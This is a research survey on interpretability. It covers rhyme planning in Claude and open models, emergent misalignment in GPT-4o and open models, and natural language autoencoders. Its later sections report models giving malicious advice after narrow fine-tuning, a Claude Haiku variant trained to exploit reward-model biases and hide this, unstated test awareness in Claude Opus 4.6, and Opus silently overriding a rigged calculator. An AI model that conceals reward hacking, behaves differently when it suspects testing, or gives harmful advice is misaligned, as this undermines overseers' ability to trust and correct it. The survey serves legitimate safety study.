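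The follow-up also found a structure for addition similar to Haiku's in the small 18-layer model, but raised doubts about how to interpret it. To add 36 and 59, Haiku seemed to estimate the size of the answer along one path and work out its last digit along another, using features that act like entries in an addition table. But separate research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. A transcoder can break a smooth shape like this into many separate features, so the table entries may partly be a product of the transcoder, in Haiku as well as in open models.

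The five organisations also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than single-layer ones, though not dramatically. Skip connections reduced the reconstruction error, as they had for Gemma 3, but did not produce better replacement models. A transcoder with a lower reconstruction error will therefore not necessarily give more complete graphs.

### Planning a rhyme in Haiku

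A language model writes one token at a time, so it could improvise a rhyming line and choose the rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to do this. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these words then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

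To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green", one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there and let Haiku write the whole line, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so the features affected more than the choice of the last word.

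They then added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, and usually made the word fit. In a poem about books, for example, it wrote that the stories made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

This is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words or Haiku did not plan the rhyme.

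### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment on a newer closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates an activation into text and back. At the line break, the text suggested that Opus planned to end the next line with "rabbit".

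They edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Opus's own activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one line compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost when it is translated into text and back.

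The experiment adds a second Claude model and a second tool, but the same company ran it, and it tested only one couplet. Opus's second line matched Haiku's word for word. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus may have learned it in training. Repeating the experiment on unpublished couplets would settle this, but outsiders can't do that.

### Do small open models plan?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched for planning with Gemma Scope's autoencoders. They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a particular later word and suppressing the feature changed the next token, removed the later word and changed something between the two.

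No feature passed the test. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word itself, so the researchers concluded that Gemma had improvised. However, their test detects plans for specific words and could miss a plan that specifies only the rhyming sound.

The same Gemma model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which meant writing a "1" later in the line. A feature for this "1" was active before the model wrote the comma leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

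Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about small models. Noting that outsiders can't reproduce the Haiku result and that cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, they used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the difference in mean activations between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another, then added it at a single token to steer the model. In Gemma 2 9B, steering from "-ing" to "-ight" changed the ending "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

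Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this alone doesn't demonstrate planning. A model that retrieves the rhyme information only at the end of the second line would also produce the new rhyme, because steering changes the information it retrieves.

Their better evidence comes from the words leading up to the second line's rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. In every model, the supplied word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance. The earlier words in the second line therefore led towards the rhyme to some degree, even in models with 1 billion parameters, though less so than in larger ones.

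Hanna and Ameisen used the open-source library and a stricter definition of planning. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the 14B model reliably chose "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models had features for the upcoming noun, but these were often too weak. Raising them to five times their usual strength made the models choose "an" much more often.

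Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 14B model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. So the model planned the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but showed little sign of choosing earlier words to fit it (backward planning).

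The graphs suggest this is because features that track the line's length cause the 14B model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second. In a few couplets, the model did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen's results and those of Maar and colleagues are both consistent with small models doing a little preparation, far less than Lindsey and colleagues saw in Haiku. They conflict less than they seem to, because the methods differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight hint in the second could affect the missing word. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word, which may have hidden a slight effect.

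Hanna and Ameisen's code is public, and they estimate that their experiments take about a day on one high-end processor. Other researchers could therefore run both tests on the same couplets.

### Does planning appear only with scale?

Haiku's plan for the rhyme was at the line break, so researchers have also looked there in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on couplets from 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In each of the three model families, the probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break more clearly in the largest model than in the smallest.

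To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations from one couplet with activations from another that had a different rhyme. These are the percentages of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
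| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. The rhyme information moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of the model's 62 layers. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Replacing the information those heads carried switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

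The other large models encoded the rhyme at the line break but did not use that information. A study using only probes would have wrongly concluded that they planned the rhyme there, as Haiku does.

Size therefore matters, but it isn't enough. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice the size of Gemma 3 27B but did not use the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, although the larger Gemma 3 12B showed none. Nobody has yet explained why those two Gemma models show the effect. Maar and colleagues also found that chat training strengthened signs of planning. Researchers have since run a poetry test on Qwen 3.6 27B with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens.

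Gemma 3 27B is the best open model so far for repeating the Haiku experiment. With the library and Gemma Scope 2's transcoders, outsiders could draw its graph for the carrot couplet and check whether features for candidate words appear at the line break. Ma and Rui showed that the rhyme sound is present there, but that doesn't mean the model plans to say "rabbit".

### Why a failure in a 2B model does not refute the Haiku finding

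Lindsey and colleagues claimed that Haiku plans some of its rhymes. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B improvised on the same prompt. Both can be true because the models differ in size, training and design. Nainani and colleagues attribute the difference to factors like these and do not dispute the Haiku result.

Results from smaller models can mislead about a larger one, even within the same family. In Gemma 3, tests found an effect at the line break in the 27B version but none in the 1B, 4B or 12B versions. Those four models share a developer and a generation, whereas Gemma 2 2B is much more distantly related to Haiku.

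The Haiku study used a transcoder with 30 million features covering every layer, while the Gemma study used separate autoencoders with about 16,000 features each. A smaller set of features is more likely to lack one for a particular planned word.

The Gemma result counts against the broader claim that any model able to rhyme must plan its rhymes. It is also a reason not to assume that other models plan their rhymes just because Haiku does.

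Somebody could refute the narrower claim only by repeating the interventions on Haiku and finding that they did not work, or that they worked for a reason unrelated to planning. Similarly, the positive result in Gemma 3 27B cannot confirm that Haiku reached the chosen word in 70% of the 25 poems.

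## Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and in open models

Outsiders couldn't rerun any part of the planning experiments on Haiku. When OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, outsiders could reproduce the behaviour because customers could fine-tune that closed model (train it further on their own data), but they couldn't look inside it. Other groups studied the same problem in open models, where they could do both.

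Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or called for enslaving humans in response to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, had no such effect, according to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025).

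GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Among the open models that Betley and colleagues tested, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at about 5%.

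### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which begins by showing that the effect isn't specific to code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any subject made GPT-4o misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered "Rob a bank" when asked for ways to make money quickly.

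To look for the cause, the researchers trained a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers and recorded the average strength of each feature.
2. They subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
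3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable people, including war criminals and fictional villains. It also responded to jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules, and distinguished these from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

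Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice.

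The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because doing so makes those answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. In support of this, steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature improved its predictions of the incorrect answers in every advice dataset and worsened its predictions of the correct answers in almost every case.

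Fine-tuning also weakens some features. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described one that is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Fine-tuning on bad advice reduced this feature's activity more than any other's, and restoring that activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models.

### Re-training, and what OpenAI released

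A little more training reversed most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. A low score therefore doesn't mean that retraining has undone the earlier change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar reversal in the open model Qwen2.5-14B, where 40 examples sharply reduced the misalignment rate.

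OpenAI released its test prompts, grading instructions and code for generating the training data. Outsiders could use these to repeat the behavioural experiments on GPT-4o as long as OpenAI offered the model for fine-tuning. As the paper describes it, the release does not include GPT-4o's weights or the autoencoder.

Two groups have confirmed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the model on insecure code and found more misalignment on all six of their tests. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered its average alignment score from 93 to 68 out of 100, while fine-tuning on secure code resulted in a score of 96. Neither group could check whether the toxic persona feature had become more active.

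OpenAI didn't publish an open-model version of its study, but it suggested in its announcement that other researchers might find the open-weight models from Turner and colleagues helpful.

### A single direction in small open models

Turner, Soligo and colleagues published two papers in June 2025, the same month as OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues summarise both. The first aimed to produce emergent misalignment in the simplest possible setting, using models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

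That is a much higher rate than in the original study, probably because Turner and colleagues used different training data, consisting of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites their finding that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. Wang and colleagues also saw less misalignment from code than from advice in GPT-4o.

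The effect required very little change to the model. Turner and colleagues could produce it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix $W$, which replaces $W$ with $W + b\,a^{\top}$. For an input $x$, the output changes by

$$(a \cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter can therefore push the output only along one direction, $b$, by an amount that depends on the input.

In the second paper, Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations without using an autoencoder. They used the difference, $v$, between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on its misaligned answers and on its aligned ones.

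Steering an aligned model with $v$ made it misaligned. Removing $v$ made many different misaligned models more aligned, not only the one it came from. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

If $v$ is (1, 1), for example, the activation (5, 1) becomes (2, −2), which is perpendicular to $v$.

Turner and colleagues' models and training data are public, and several later studies have used them. Others can therefore repeat these experiments as well as the behavioural tests.

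### Persona features in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Arditi and Chen began a similar search in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports their results. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Turner and colleagues' medical data, and trained their own autoencoders with about 131,000 features. In both models, fine-tuning strengthened features for villains, manipulation or sarcasm. Removing ten such features from one layer significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

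Unlike OpenAI, they trained the autoencoders on the chat models rather than the base models, included a small amount of misaligned text in the training data, and compared activations only at the last token before the reply. In Llama, the ten features also became surprisingly active after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. This result fits the persona explanation less well.

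Arditi and Chen released the autoencoders and code. Visitors can search the features for Llama on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used these autoencoders with Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on bad medical, legal and security advice, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. From the features that had increased most, they picked about 30 per model whose labels seemed relevant. About a fifth of these could cause misalignment in an aligned model.

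The strongest feature was one in Gemma 3 27B for jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than fine-tuning had. It closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, but outsiders can test the Gemma feature.

Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with features picked at random from the same lists of largest increases. With the best setting for each feature, the random features caused misalignment in an average of at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by label. The labels were therefore informative, even though most of the chosen features had little effect.

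These results are more encouraging for autoencoders than the tests on Gemma described earlier. Wang and colleagues say their study made them more positive about the method because the method quickly gave them hypotheses to test. Peng and colleagues defend this use of autoencoders.

### Not every open model shows the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs: Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in one run. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

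This doesn't contradict the high rates that Turner and colleagues found in small models, because those models were fine-tuned on bad advice instead of code. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post, describes another failure with code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned using a low-memory version of LoRA, slipped into writing code instead of becoming misaligned.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If fine-tuning raises the rate of a behaviour from $r$ to $r'$, their score is

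$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible increase. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. But the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the study does not test Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the effect was consistent only in models above 200 billion.

Qwen3.8-27B may also be less resistant to emergent misalignment than it looks. It has two kinds of attention layers, and the LoRA adapters changed attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. A researcher who had chosen this model as an open proxy for GPT-4o and used the same adapters would have found almost no emergent misalignment.

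### What the two accounts share

OpenAI's study and the work of Turner, Soligo and colleagues both found that fine-tuning on several unrelated kinds of bad advice changes a model's activations in a similar way. Both also found that adding or removing a single direction can cause or reduce misalignment, and that different directions produce different kinds of bad behaviour.

If OpenAI's autoencoder had produced misleading features, a rerun with the same autoencoder would have repeated the problem. Soligo and colleagues used no autoencoder, so such a flaw can't explain their result. They also used different models, data and code for finding the direction. Their result therefore makes the general claim more credible than a successful rerun would have.

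The studies were not fully independent. OpenAI took its 44 prompts from the original study, and Turner and colleagues used that study's graders. Vetter and colleagues note that language models had also written all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned open models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, the effect did not reliably appear. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data made GPT-4o somewhat misaligned only when it also made the model incoherent, and that such data barely activated the toxic persona feature.

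Models with similar misalignment rates can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

The idea of a persona rests mainly on the autoencoder studies, because an autoencoder feature comes with texts that suggest what it represents, while the direction found by Soligo and colleagues has no label. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4o has a similar direction or, if it does, how that direction relates to the toxic persona feature.

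Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one end of the scale or the other 73% of the time, up from 19% (training on secure code raised it to 48%). GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models showed the same pattern. To look for a cause, they examined Qwen3-235B's activations, which varied along fewer directions from character to character after training on insecure code. They could not examine the GPT models' activations, so their internal explanation rests on the open model.

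### Does narrow fine-tuning leave unusually visible traces?

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) raise an objection that applies to all these studies. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared the average activations on the first five tokens. The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, it pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments".

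The researchers then gave the results to an AI agent and let it ask each model up to five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, six of which came from Turner and colleagues. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The researchers found little or no trace in models that had gone through ordinary chat training.

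They suspect the traces come from a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, training can reduce the loss by making the model represent that theme all the time. Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the traces, though they tested this on models trained to believe false facts, not on misaligned ones.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with such narrow training data, misaligned features should be among the most noticeable changes. Finding these features in both GPT-4o and open models may therefore partly reflect how researchers trained the models.

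The objection is weaker against the claim that the features cause misalignment. Training on correct advice would also leave a trace of the subject, but the toxic persona feature distinguished incorrect from correct advice across all the subjects. Vetter and colleagues compared models trained on bad and good advice in the same field, which largely controls for the subject. Steering also worked in models that had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, so the direction was not a by-product of that training.

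OpenAI also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, even though the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the correct answers were on the same subject as the incorrect ones, so the training was still narrow.

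The feature may have detected a change that the tests missed. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of good assistant behaviour. The models looked aligned on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt set up a coding context. This happened in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open DeepSeek-V3.1.

None of this shows that comparing activations would reveal an unknown fault after ordinary training, which changes many things at once. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI expect the comparison to find fewer of the relevant features in that case. They tried a method that needs only one model. It takes an aligned and a misaligned reply to the same prompt and estimates how much each feature contributed to one rather than the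 other.

On a model trained on bad health advice, the new method found more features that could change the behaviour than the before-and-after comparison did. It also did better on a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature, for provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both models. Outsiders can't check this result, but they could apply the method to Turner and colleagues' models, and to versions trained on more varied data.

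## Natural language autoencoders for Claude and for open models

To find out what a feature such as OpenAI's toxic persona represents, researchers have to read the texts on which it is most active. In May 2026 Anthropic published work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation directly into a few paragraphs of English. They used an NLA for the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for things that Claude represents internally but doesn't write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. The company released NLAs for four open-weight models alongside the Claude study, and outsiders have since tested them.

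### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, $h$, and writes a text, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this text and estimates the activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

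AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The average is over many activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and over the different texts the verbalizer might write for each activation. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal but passes the activation through a list of feature strengths instead of a text.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved, so the researchers added a warm start. They cut documents off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be keeping track of at each point. They then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance.

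The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because ordinary training can't trace the reconstruction error back through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and a text gets a higher reward when its reconstruction error is lower. If three texts lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third text more likely and the first less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same texts, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from changing its writing too much. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

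The two models could have developed a private code, for example one in which the order of the paragraphs carried information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

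A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it could also suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such unstated suspicion in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and ran the NLA on them. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 resulting texts.

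Anthropic's summary of the study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of test awareness in 16% of responses on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, though Claude never wrote in any of the responses on that test that it suspected one. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

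Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as they expected. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 tests. They also steered Opus with a direction calculated from prompts that say a test is under way. Adding the direction raised the measure on all six tests, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

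These results can be used to compare tests, but the percentages depend on arbitrary choices. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would flag at least as many responses. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude openly wrote about a test in more responses than the NLA flagged, probably because the 50 tokens checked often didn't include that passage. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

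### Checking the case studies

In several case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to form a hypothesis about Claude and then tested it by other means. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached its most obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

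In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

A third experiment tested whether editing the NLA's text could change Opus's behaviour. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number but included a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. As in the rhyme experiment, they edited the text, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service, so outsiders can't easily confirm even this behaviour, which can be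 tested without access to activations.

The checks make these explanations credible, but they don't show that anyone needed an NLA to find them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four of the study's puzzles, including the Russian replies and the calculator, to two older Claude models. The models had no access to activations, and their training ended before the NLA paper appeared. For every puzzle, each model included the published explanation among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An NLA may still help an investigator choose between plausible guesses.

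### The hidden motive in a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant

Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an investigator tries to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier Anthropic study. Its training data included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this behavior.

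The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the target knew about the biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement, though the agent still failed in most games. The NLA helped it explain the odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number it found. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they did well without an NLA because they quickly found the invented documents.

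The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer of this model represented the biases, and they trained the NLA there. A real investigator might not have that information. The output of NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

The NLA might also have drawn on knowledge from outside the activation. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had already learned from the invented documents. This possibility makes the game weaker evidence that an NLA accurately describes activations, though it hardly matters to an investigator, who learns the secret either way.

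### False details

NLAs often invent details. One text for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become much rarer with training.

Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the texts for several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the prompt, which they could check by reading it, so the patterns may not hold for claims about what Claude is planning or suspects.

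Deleting true claims from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, as expected if the true claims reflect the activation. The difference was too noisy to be used to judge whether any one claim was true.

### The open versions

Anthropic's release included training code and trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. kitft's *NLA Models* provides a verbalizer and a reconstructor for each on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia hosts the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so visitors can use them without their own hardware.

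Anthropic did not release the NLAs for Claude. It could in principle publish a sparse autoencoder for Claude while keeping the model secret. But an NLA's verbalizer is a modified copy of the whole model, so publishing it would reveal much of what Anthropic keeps private.

The open NLAs reconstruct activations about as well as those for Claude. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives a reconstruction score of 0.752 for the Qwen NLA on its training data. For Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

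The training data differs, however. About 95% of the text used for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations and other data from later stages of Claude models' training. For the open NLAs, half of the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chat data. Relative to their performance on other text, the open NLAs might therefore work better on conversations than the Claude NLAs do.

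Outsiders have also used the published method on other models. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* adapts the released code for a much smaller model. *Exploring generalization in NLA's* describes another reproduction and suggests that verbalizers trained at a few layers can also work on the layers between them.

### Testing the open NLAs on competition mathematics

The most detailed outside test examined whether an NLA can show how a model solves a problem when the model can't write out its reasoning. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) gave Qwen, Gemma 27B and Llama about 900 competition problems from US middle schools and Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer immediately. To help them, the prompt included ten solved examples and stated each problem five times.

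The researchers ran the NLA on the last token before the answer. AI graders then judged whether the resulting text mentioned the answer, a plausible method, intermediate values or a mistake that would explain a wrong answer.

Gemma and Llama got fewer than a fifth of the problems right. An NLA can't reveal reasoning that didn't happen, so Hu and Greenblatt focused on the 123 easiest problems, as estimated by Claude Opus 4.5. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these. The table shows how often the NLA's text met each standard:

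| | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Makes clear which number is the answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Gives a reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The autoencoder's text included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most texts were much less coherent, and those for Qwen were almost useless.

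Wrong answers matter most for safety, since an investigator wants to know why a model went wrong. Each model gave 78 wrong answers on the easiest problems, and no text identified a mistake that convincingly explained any of them. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers on the full set, and only two texts identified such a mistake.

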